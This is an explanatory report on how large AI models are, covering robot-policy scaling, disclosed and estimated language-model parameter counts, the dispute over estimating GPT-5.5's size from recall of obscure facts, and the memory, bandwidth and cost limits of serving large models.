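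*Physical AI* reports that no study has yet established the compute-optimal size of a robot policy. The closest measurement it cites comes from self-driving cars, where the best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. If compute $C$ is proportional to parameters times data, the best size grows roughly as $C^{0.6}$. However, driving data is far cheaper to collect than recordings of robot hands because cars record it passively.

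*RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted curves to the lowest error that robot world models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters reached at each compute budget. It then kept the type of curve that best predicted models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. This suggests that performance at larger sizes is somewhat predictable, but the larger models were not an independent test of the curve because they were used to choose it.

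### Prediction error and success on real robots

When only the amount of pretraining data changes, lower prediction error usually goes with more success. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained a model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person human video and fitted its error in predicting hand movements with

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

They give $D$ in hours, but this must be a mistake, because the squared error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours. With $D$ in thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range they tested. After fine-tuning on robot demonstrations, the average task-completion score on five difficult tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, rose from 0.30 to 0.71.

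The fit is almost perfect within this range, but the law can't continue indefinitely. It reaches zero error at about 3 million hours.

*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) found the same pattern with robot data. As the pretraining data grew from 200 to 3,000 hours, action error fell and success on real robots rose, both roughly linearly with the logarithm of the hours.

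The simulated tests in *EgoStudy* were less conclusive. As the amount of human video increased a hundredfold, the vision-language-action model's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so the difference could be due to chance. Only predictions of wrist position improved consistently, while predictions of wrist rotation and finger movements, which delicate tasks depend on, did not.

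Prediction error is a worse guide for choosing between versions of a model from the same training run. *Physical AI* cites a study in which the version with the lowest validation error did significantly worse than the version with the highest success rate. One reason is that an early error can take the robot into a situation that no demonstration covered, where its next action is likely to be worse. If a model errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in situations an expert would reach, the gap between its total performance and the expert's over $T$ steps can grow as fast as $T^2\epsilon$. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the gap at the same error rate.

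Squared error can also penalize a sensible choice. If half the demonstrators reach around the left side of a cup and half around the right, the predicted path with the lowest average error runs into the cup. Generalist therefore also measures whether the model's actions stay close to something a person did.

The Xiaomi results are the clearest warning against choosing a model's size by prediction error alone. Judged by prediction error, parameters looked much less important than data, but on real robots, doubling either brought similar gains. A developer who looked only at prediction error might have chosen the 2.6-billion-parameter model and lost 14 percentage points in success rate.

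## How many parameters recent language models have

A robot model's backbone usually comes from a language-model developer, so robotics teams depend on the sizes those developers choose. Some developers release their models' weights, which are the trained values of the parameters, so anyone who downloads one of these open-weight models can count its parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the size of their leading models. Most of the publicly known sizes since 2023 are therefore for open-weight models, and larger models may be in use.

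### Disclosed sizes

| Model | Developer | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 530 billion |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | July 2024 | 123 billion | 123 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
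| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion (input), 16 billion (output) |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion |
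| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | probably 104 billion |

The first five models are dense, and the rest are mixtures of experts.

The two largest models, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K3's model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*) lists 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as its predecessor had (*Kimi K2*, 2025). The company released K3's weights on 27 July 2026 (SemiAnalysis, *Inference Dashboard*) and K3.1 Pro's in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). K3.1 Pro's download page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*) gives the same total as for K3, which suggests that K3.1 Pro is the same network with further training. If so, the two models also have the same number of active parameters.

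Microsoft's text model MAI-Base-2 matches K3's total but uses fewer parameters per token.

Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Mistral Large 4 all take images as well as text, so they are generalist models in a limited sense. K3 has about 2,400 times as many parameters as Gato and uses about 90 times as many for each token. Unlike Gato, it doesn't have to control a robot in real time.

### Total and active parameters give different rankings

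Kimi K3 has more than five times as many total parameters as PaLM but uses less than a fifth as many per token. All five dense models in the table use more parameters per token than any of the mixture-of-experts models. K3 needs about 60% as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3 did in 2020.

A model's total parameter count can rise while the number of parameters it uses for some tokens falls. DeepSeek (2026) replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash in September. The new model has almost twice as many parameters in total, but it uses 38% fewer for each token it reads and 23% more for each token it writes.

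DeepSeek also began phasing out V4-Pro, its largest model. Since 14 September it has sent V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, and it will do so until a larger V4.1-Pro is ready. V4.1-Flash has about a third as many parameters as V4-Pro in total, and uses about a sixth as many for each token it reads and a third as many for each token it writes. Despite its smaller size, V4.1-Flash scored about as well as V4-Pro when DeepSeek tested both models before their final stages of training. It scored 74.1 against 73.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and 83.4 against 84.4 on AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams.

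Growth rates also depend on whether total or active parameters are counted, and on the starting model. From Megatron-Turing NLG to Kimi K3, the total grew by about 42% a year, while the active count fell by about 29% a year. In January 2021, Google researchers described the Switch Transformer, an experimental mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters. From that model to K3, the total grew by only about 11% a year. In 2026, the research firm Omdia put the growth in model size since 2021 at about 5% a year. That rate may make sense as an average over many models, including small ones, but it doesn't describe the largest models in the table. At 5% a year, Megatron-Turing NLG's 530 billion parameters would have grown to about 670 billion by July 2026.

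### What a developer counts

A model's parameter total depends on what the developer includes. DeepSeek's figure of 552 billion for V4.1-Flash covers only the main network. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, lists another 196 billion parameters of "Engram" memory, which stores information about short sequences of tokens. Including them raises the total by 36%, to 748 billion.

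V4.1-Flash also has no single active parameter count. If an agent reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000, the model uses an average of 8.7 billion parameters per token. The average is higher for an agent that writes more.

Sources differ slightly on how many active parameters Mistral Large 4 has. Mistral AI's announcement, *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, and its documentation, *Mistral Large 4*, both give 49 billion, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives 52 billion. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, explains that the larger figure includes the embedding and output layers. The dispute between Kaplan and Chinchilla was also partly about whether to count these layers.

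Outsiders have made much larger errors. Before Moonshot published K3's active count, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a newsletter article, estimated it at 50 billion, less than half the true figure. The estimate matches a simple calculation. K3 sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, and 16/896 of 2.8 trillion is 50 billion. But some parts of the network process every token. Let $S$ be the parameters that K3 always uses and $R$ those in the experts it chooses between, both in billions:

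$$S + R = 2800, \qquad S + \frac{16}{896}R = 104$$

The solution is $R \approx 2745$ and $S \approx 55$. About 2% of K3's parameters are always in use, but they make up more than half of its active parameters.

### Flagship models shrank in 2023 and 2024

Before 2023, the largest language models were growing quickly. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024, for Epoch AI) puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 1.8 trillion, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. Erdil thought the leading models in December 2024, when he was writing, had only 200 to 400 billion parameters. If growth had continued at the rate between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the largest would have had about 8 trillion by then.

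Part of his evidence came from open-weight models. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, ranked highest among them on the firm Artificial Analysis's index of many tests, and both did better than the original GPT-4. Developers could therefore match GPT-4 with a far smaller model, which made it plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic had done the same.

To estimate the size of closed models, Erdil used price and speed. On the same chips, a larger model costs more per token, produces tokens more slowly, or both. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, $30 for its successor GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens a second for each user, while GPT-4o produced 100 to 150. Erdil turned these figures into a size in three steps:

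1. He assumed that an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3 an hour.
2. For GPT-4 and for imaginary scaled-down versions of it, he used an Epoch AI model to calculate the cost per token at each speed.
3. He looked for a version that could comfortably produce more than 100 tokens a second at a cost that left OpenAI a plausible profit.

This pointed to a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

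Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model, was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, generating about 60 tokens a second at $15 per million output tokens. A company with a very efficient set-up might just have broken even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. Anthropic probably charged well above its costs, so Erdil guessed that Sonnet was much smaller than GPT-4, at around 400 billion parameters.

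These estimates depend on two numbers that OpenAI keeps secret, its profit margin and the size of GPT-4. If GPT-4 had 1.2 trillion parameters, an eighth of that would be 150 billion.

A model's price and speed are also better evidence of its active parameters than of its total. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Mistral Large 4 both use 49 billion parameters per token, but the first has 1.6 trillion in total and the second has 1.05 trillion. Even an exact active count is therefore not enough to work out the total.

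The conclusion that models became smaller is better supported than the estimates of individual sizes. GPT-4o cost a sixth as much as GPT-4, which would be hard to explain unless it was much smaller, and Llama 3.1 405B was also smaller than PaLM. But Erdil compared total parameter counts. Many researchers believe GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, so the dense Llama 3.1 405B may well have used more parameters per token than GPT-4.

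Erdil gave several reasons why models shrank. Demand jumped after the release of ChatGPT, so developers paid more attention to running costs and trained smaller models on more tokens. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version, for example, took far more training compute than the Llama 2 model of the same size. Developers had also concluded from the Chinchilla law that their models were too large for their data. They learned to distil large models by training small ones to match them. New reasoning methods had models write many tokens before answering, which made cheap, fast tokens more valuable. Developers also started using compute to generate training data, which raised the cost of training without making models larger.

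### The return to larger models

Erdil didn't expect the shrinking to continue. The switch to Chinchilla could happen only once, and he thought demand was unlikely to jump so suddenly again. He also thought better chips would favour larger models, because a large model gains more than a small one from extra computation at answering time. He made two forecasts:

- There was an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, probably due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.
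- There was a 60% chance that the largest models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

Language models did stop shrinking, as he predicted. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had about 2.5 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, and Kimi K3, released a year later, had 2.8 times as many as K2.

His first forecast can't be checked, because it was mainly about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and neither company has disclosed their size. Among the open-weight models in the table, K3 was the first to pass 1.8 trillion parameters, about a year later than he expected.

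The second forecast runs until about mid-2028. If disclosed total parameter counts kept growing as fast as they did between K2 and K3, they would increase tenfold in a little over two years, and the forecast would be wrong. But those two models may exaggerate the trend, since Moonshot was probably catching up with closed models that were already larger.

Developers went back to storing more parameters, but they kept the number of active parameters, and so the computation per token, low. No mixture-of-experts model in the table uses anywhere near as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1, which uses all 405 billion.

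### Estimating size from obscure facts

Another way to estimate a closed model's size is to test how many obscure facts it can recall. A model can solve an algebra problem by reasoning, but to give the date a particular university in Taiwan opened, it must have stored that date in its parameters. A network can store only a limited amount of information per parameter, so a model that recalls more obscure facts is probably larger.

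DeepSeek's V4-Flash reasoned about as well as its V4-Pro when given a larger budget for thinking, but the company found that it did slightly worse on tests of pure knowledge.

In April 2026, Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, published size estimates for dozens of closed models based on this idea. He called his questions "incompressible knowledge probes" because a model can't answer them without storing the facts, however well it is trained. He estimated that GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely on social media. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a LessWrong post, explains and tests the method.

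Li assembled 1,400 questions and sorted them into seven tiers of 200, using six "landmark" models of increasing size. The smallest has 0.5 billion parameters, and the largest two are Kimi K2.5, with 1 trillion, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belonged to a tier if that tier's landmark model could answer it and the one below could not. The top tier held the questions that none of the six could answer. The easiest questions ask for facts such as the capital of Portugal, while many of the hardest ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist.

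A model earned one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining to answer and minus one for a wrong answer. Li averaged the points within each tier and then across tiers to get a score $A$. He fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

$$A = 0.132 + 0.147\,\log_{10} N$$

$N$ is the total parameter count in billions. The line explained about 92% of the variation in the scores. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solved the equation for $N$:

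$$N = 10^{(A-0.132)/0.147}$$

Small differences in the score make large differences in the estimated size. This formula gives 9.7 trillion parameters for a score of about 0.72, but only 2.1 trillion for a score of 0.62. The 9.7 trillion estimate is also far outside the range of the data, since the largest open model in the fit had only a sixth as many parameters.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

Benjamin and Lawrence, who wrote the LessWrong post, reran Li's code and found two serious problems.

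The more important one was that the code replaced every negative tier score with zero, although according to the paper a score could fall below zero. This floor mattered most for small models, which often guess wrongly. Models under 1 billion parameters scored about 0.05 with the floor and about −0.39 without it, while models above 500 billion parameters dropped only from 0.57 to 0.51. Removing the floor therefore made the line much steeper, with each tenfold increase in size adding about 0.28 to the score instead of 0.15. On a steeper line, GPT-5.5's lead over the open models corresponds to a smaller difference in size.

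The other problem was ambiguous or wrong questions, and Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name that several established researchers share. One question asked which country contains Cape Simpson and accepted only Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica each have one too.

After fixing both problems, they got about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They did not present these as the true sizes. Removing the floor had widened the 90% range from a factor of 3 in either direction to a factor of 5.7, so their range for GPT-5.5 runs from about 0.3 to 8.6 trillion. They took the change as evidence that the method was unreliable.

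One commenter objected that any scoring rule is arbitrary and that the version without a floor predicts the sizes of open models less well. That is true, since the share of variation explained by the line fell from 92% to 82%. But a good fit to open models doesn't lead to a single answer for closed ones. In his reply to the post, Li listed the results of different choices:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Open models used | Variation explained | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
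|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | makes no difference | all | 91% | 7.6 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| Half a point | yes | all | 92% | 8.3 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Half a point | no | all | 88% | 3.1 trillion | 1.8 trillion |
| One point | yes | all | 92% | 8.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| One point | no | all | 78% | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| None | makes no difference | mixtures of experts | 67% | 10.4 trillion | 2.0 trillion |

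The estimate for GPT-5.5 is almost two thirds lower in the version that explains 88% of the variation than in the one that explains 92%. Benjamin and Lawrence also tried a penalty of a quarter of a point, which fitted the open models better than any version in the table but gave estimates for closed models that seemed quite low to them. The estimated relative size of the two closed models also changes between versions. GPT-5.5 is estimated to be five times the size of Opus 4.7 in the last row and the same size in the row above.

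Li's original scoring put Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 163 trillion parameters based only on the questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Gemini's scores are too high in any case, because Li used the model to sort the hard questions.

Li accepted the criticism. He wrote that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the method could not yet reliably measure closed models. He also said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days and that nobody had reviewed the work before he posted it.

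He has since revised the paper. The new version has no penalty for wrong answers, drops 89 ambiguous questions, uses 93 open models and reports ranges. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate in his reply, which also used no penalty, was 7.6 trillion, so it fell by more than a third for reasons other than the penalty.

Li tested the revised method by hiding the size of each open model in turn and predicting it from the others. The typical error was a factor of about 1.5, but some errors were much bigger. The method estimated about 490 billion parameters for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron that has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

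Without the penalty, a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that guesses wrongly. The revised estimates fall from 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8, but Li doesn't think Anthropic shrank its models that much. The later models decline to answer far more often, so he treats their estimates as lower bounds.

The core idea has held up better than the estimates. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that open models' recall of obscure facts rises steadily with the logarithm of their size. They also found that a model released in 2026 recalls no more of these facts than one of the same size from 2023, although models of a given size now score much higher on tests of coding and general knowledge.

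Total parameters predict recall slightly better than active parameters do, with typical errors of a factor of 1.5 versus 1.7. This gives developers a reason to keep increasing total parameters even when they limit the computation per token.

### Is GPT-5.5 larger than Kimi K3?

Published estimates for GPT-5.5 range from 1.5 to 10.4 trillion parameters, so it could be anywhere from about half to nearly four times the size of Kimi K3. In Moonshot's comparison, both models score 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but this is weak evidence that they are similar in size, because reasoning scores have improved so much among models of a given size.

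Comparisons between open-weight models are more reliable, provided that they compare totals with totals and active counts with active counts. The uncertainty in these comparisons comes from what the developer includes in the count. It is usually a few per cent, though it can reach a third or more for a model with a separate memory like V4.1-Flash's. For an estimate of a closed model's size, a fair range is at least a factor of three in either direction, and wider if the model is larger than any in the fit. Such an estimate can distinguish a model with 100 billion parameters from one with 2 trillion, but it can't rank the leading closed models or show whether one release is larger than the last.

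Kimi K3 could reduce some of this uncertainty. Researchers know its size, and it is 75% larger than the biggest model Li used, so they could test whether the line still holds above 1.6 trillion parameters.

Combining the two methods could also help, since price and speed mainly limit the active parameter count while recall reflects the total. Erdil estimated about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, while Li first estimated 720 billion. If Erdil's estimate could be off by a factor of two and Li's by a factor of three, the ranges overlap between 240 and 400 billion. That overlap is only as reliable as the assumptions behind each range, but it fits Erdil's view that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4.

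## Memory, bandwidth and the cost of running a large model

At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes (TB). A chip from Nvidia's newest generation has 0.288 TB of fast memory, so a company running K3 has to spread it over at least five chips. A model that fits in memory may still be too slow or too expensive to use.

### How a model writes one token

A language model first reads a whole request at once, then writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token takes four steps:

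1. The chips read the first layer's parameters from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. The processor can hold only a small part of a large model, so it has to read the parameters again for every token.
2. The processor multiplies the incoming numbers by the parameters and adds up the products.
3. If several chips share a layer, each now has only part of the result. They exchange these parts and add them together, typically four times per layer.
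4. After the last layer, the software picks the next token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates how long this takes. For a dense model on a single chip, the time per token is

$$t = \max\left(\frac{pN}{W},\ \frac{2Nb}{F}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ is the number of bytes per parameter, $W$ is the memory bandwidth (the bytes a chip can read per second) and $F$ is the number of FLOP it can do per second. The batch size $b$ is the number of requests the chip processes together. The first term is the time for reading the parameters and the second is the time for arithmetic. The total time is the longer of the two, because a chip can read the next parameters while it multiplies by the previous ones.

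Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). An Nvidia H100 chip, which reads memory at 3.3 TB per second, needs 21 milliseconds to read the parameters but only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token of one request. The processor is therefore idle almost all the time, and could handle other requests with the same parameters at almost no extra cost. The two times become equal at a batch size of $pF/2W$, where $p$ is the number of bytes per parameter, $F$ is the chip's arithmetic operations per second and $W$ is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. This is about 300 here and doesn't depend on the size of the model. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and adding requests slows every request without making tokens cheaper.

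If the chip costs $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $12 with one request at a time and 4 cents with 300 at once. The 4-cent figure is an ideal that doesn't account for the memory each request needs. Erdil's full model, which includes that memory and other practical limits, gives 27 cents for the same Llama model at 107 tokens a second.

The blog post *token economics* (2026) compares a batch to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds carrying 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. A request that has just missed one batch waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next, which then takes another 20 milliseconds to run. At that rate, one rack (a cabinet of linked chips) produces 100,000 to 150,000 tokens a second.

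The chips can process thousands of input tokens in one pass over the parameters, but they need a new pass for each token they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At the chips' nominal speeds, one pass over the parameters takes 0.9 milliseconds. Processing an 8,000-token input takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per request, so arithmetic takes longer than reading memory for all but the smallest batches. Writing 1,000 tokens then takes 1,000 passes, or 868 milliseconds of memory reading for the whole batch, plus about half a millisecond per request.

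Companies can overlap the two stages by using idle arithmetic units to process new inputs while the memory is being used to generate answers. With this overlap, the rack in Epoch AI's example reaches the arithmetic limit at about 870 simultaneous requests. If the inputs are 25,000 tokens long, it reaches the limit at 130, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input length.

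### The key-value cache

So that attention doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token, the model stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token in every layer. The keys determine how relevant that token is to a later one, and the values hold the information to pass on. Together these form the key-value cache, whose size in bytes is

$$h \cdot d \cdot n_{layers} \cdot \ell \cdot b \cdot p$$

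where $h$ is the number of key and value lists per token in each layer, $d$ is the length of each list, $\ell$ is the length of the text and $p$ is now the bytes per stored number. All the requests in a batch share one copy of the parameters, but each needs its own cache.

Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache heavily, but 8,000 tokens still take up about 280 MB, as much memory as 560 million parameters at 4 bits each. A coding agent with 128,000 tokens of history needs about 4.5 GB, as much as 9 billion parameters. About 110 such agents need as much memory as the whole trillion-parameter model.

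Caches also use up bandwidth, since the chips must read a request's entire cache for every token they generate. With 500 of these agents, the chips read 2.2 TB of caches and 0.5 TB of parameters in each pass. Halving the number of parameters while keeping the caches the same size would cut this reading by only 9%. Keeping the total parameter count down therefore saves little bandwidth in long agent sessions.

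A mixture of experts reads only its active parameters when it serves one request, but different requests in a batch need different experts. If each token picks its experts independently and evenly, the share of experts that a batch needs is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)^{b}$$

where $s$ is the total number of experts divided by the number active for one token. For Kimi K3, which uses 16 of 896 experts, $s$ is 56. A batch of 100 requests therefore needs about 84% of the experts. In a busy service, K3's total parameter count determines how much the chips read, while the active count determines how much they multiply.

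Memory capacity matters less when a model generates tokens quickly. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read all 80 GB of its memory, so a service that has to generate each token faster than that, without shortcuts, can't use the full 80 GB. Erdil therefore expects bandwidth or communication to become the limit before capacity does at speeds above about 41 tokens a second per user.

### Where the square root comes from

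Dividing a model among $n$ chips cuts the reading time to $1/n$, but the chips then have to exchange results. In Erdil's simple model, each exchange passes through a group of about $\sqrt{n}$ chips, because the most efficient way to divide a large matrix is along both its rows and its columns. Each hop from chip to chip takes about a microsecond. At the critical batch size, the time per token is

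$$t(n) = 2a\left(\sqrt{n}-1\right) + \frac{M}{n}$$

$M = pN/W$ is the time one chip would need to read the whole model, and $a$ is the number of layers times four exchanges times the delay per hop. Setting the derivative to zero gives the fastest arrangement:

$$n^{*} = \left(\frac{M}{a}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad t_{min} = 3\,a^{2/3}M^{1/3} - 2a$$

For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 16 bits, $a$ is 0.32 milliseconds and $M$ is 42. The model runs fastest on 26 chips, at 234 tokens a second, and adding more chips would slow it down.

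For large models, the first term of $t_{min}$ dominates. Its factor $M^{1/3}$ makes the time grow with the cube root of the parameter count and fall with the cube root of bandwidth. Larger models also tend to have more layers, which adds exchanges. Among the models that Hoffmann's team trained, the number of layers grew roughly as $N^{1/4}$, so $a^{2/3}$ contributes another $N^{1/6}$. Adding the exponents, $1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2$, gives

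$$t_{min} \propto \frac{\sqrt{N}}{W^{1/3}}$$

A dense model with four times the parameters runs at about half the speed, and a chip with eight times the bandwidth doubles the speed.

The square-root rule fits measurements well. Google researchers got PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters down to 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Given the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, recommends both rules only for rough comparisons.

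They also give a first estimate of how faster hardware increases the feasible model size. At a fixed speed, $N$ can grow as $W^{2/3}$, so doubling the bandwidth allows a dense model about 1.6 times as large. Halving the delay between chips would allow one 2.5 times as large, so delay matters more than bandwidth here. Nvidia's new Rubin chip has 5.8 times the bandwidth of an H100, which would allow a model 3.2 times as large at the same top speed. On a single chip, which doesn't have to communicate with others, the feasible size is proportional to bandwidth.

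The simple model underestimates the cost of speed. It implies that running at top speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest possible service. Erdil's full model, which accounts for the limited bandwidth of the links between chips, gives a much wider range of costs.

Speculative decoding partly overcomes the speed limit. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those consistent with its own probabilities. The output distribution stays the same, but each round of reading and communication now yields several tokens. Erdil estimated that this could double the speed of large models at the same cost. For current implementations, Epoch AI assumes a threefold speedup in the writing stage, as long as memory bandwidth is the limit.

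### How many parameters fit in a rack

A GB200 NVL72 rack has 13.4 TB of memory and a combined bandwidth of 576 TB per second, according to NVIDIA. Suppose half of the memory holds parameters and the other half holds caches. At 4 bits, each parameter takes up half a byte, so the number that fits is

$$\frac{6.7\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{0.5\ \text{bytes}} = 13.4\ \text{trillion}$$

Kimi K3 would fill only about a tenth of the rack's memory, so the memory of one rack does not explain why open-weight models stay below 3 trillion parameters.

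Fitting 13.4 trillion parameters in memory is easier than running them at a useful speed. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6. The calculations matched the tests best when Epoch AI assumed that the chips reached 30% of their nominal memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Epoch AI also assumes that 35 tokens a second is the slowest speed users find acceptable.

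The last two columns of this table are estimates based on those figures, assuming that each pass reads as many bytes from caches as from parameters and that speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass.

| Rack of 72 chips | Memory | Bandwidth | Parameters that fit in half the memory | Parameters at 35 tokens a second, one per pass | The same, with speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
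| Nvidia GB200 | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s | 13.4 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 13.4 trillion |
| Nvidia GB300 | 20.7 TB | 576 TB/s | 20.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 13.9 trillion |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 20.7 trillion | 9.9 trillion | 20.7 trillion |
| AMD Helios | 31 TB | 1,670 TB/s | 31 trillion | 11.8 trillion | 31 trillion |

The GB300 has 54% more memory than the GB200 but the same bandwidth, so at 35 tokens a second it can run hardly any more parameters. Its extra memory is more useful for slower work, such as overnight jobs. Vera Rubin has the same nominal memory as the GB300, but its extra bandwidth makes all of it usable at that speed.

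These figures leave out arithmetic, so they apply only to mixtures of experts with few active parameters. A dense model with 13.4 trillion parameters would need 27 trillion FLOP per token. At the 65% arithmetic efficiency that Epoch AI found, a GB200 rack could serve only about 500 people at 35 tokens a second each. The 30% bandwidth figure comes from tests of existing Nvidia chips, so the newer racks may do better or worse.

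Published memory specifications differ between sources and change over time. NVIDIA lists 20 TB of memory for the GB300 NVL72, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 278 GB of usable memory per chip, slightly below the nominal 288 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave a Rubin chip's bandwidth as 22 TB per second at launch, but NVIDIA now lists 19.2 TB per second. Schilling reported in *Für Vera Rubin* in October 2026 that NVIDIA had lowered its requirements for memory speed.

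NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks are already in wide use. The company ships more than 1,000 of them a month, according to a December news report by 박 (2026), *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. The first large deployments of AMD's Helios are due in the second half of 2026, according to AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*.

A company can run a model too large for one rack's memory by placing some layers in one rack and the rest in another, and passing each token's intermediate results between them. Erdil considers splitting a model this way worthwhile only when it would not fit in one rack, because the split adds communication and divides the batch into smaller groups.

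### Training a smaller model for longer

Even a model that runs fast enough may cost more over its lifetime than a smaller one of the same quality. Sardana and colleagues look for the size that minimizes training and running compute together,

$$6ND + 2NS$$

while keeping the loss $L(N,D)$ fixed. $S$ is the number of tokens the model will process for its users.

One per cent more parameters adds one per cent to both terms, but one per cent more data adds one per cent only to the first. At the best size, the benefits must be in the same ratio as the costs. With the Chinchilla formula, this gives

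$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}\left(1+\frac{S}{3D}\right)$$

Without users, $S$ is zero and the equation reduces to the ordinary Chinchilla condition. If the model will serve three times as many tokens as it trained on, the bracket equals 2, so extra parameters are worth adding only if they reduce the loss at least twice as much as the same percentage of extra data. The equation has no general closed-form solution, so Sardana's team solved it numerically.

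In one of their cases, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 5 trillion tokens:

| | Chinchilla-style model | Lowest total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 3.27 trillion |
| Training compute | $2.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP | $3.2\times10^{23}$ FLOP |
| Running compute | $3.0\times10^{23}$ FLOP | $1.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP |
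| Total | $5.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP | $4.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP |

The smaller model takes 15% more compute to train and 45% less to run, for a total saving of 16%. The team used DeepMind's original constants, which is why the first model has 52 training tokens per parameter instead of 20.

Counting dollars instead of FLOP makes the best model smaller still, at 8.6 billion parameters and 12.1 trillion training tokens, and raises the saving to 58%. This result assumes that chips reach 50% of their peak arithmetic speed in training but only 1% when generating answers. Large batches can raise the 1% figure a lot, which would make the best model larger.

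### What reasoning models and agents change

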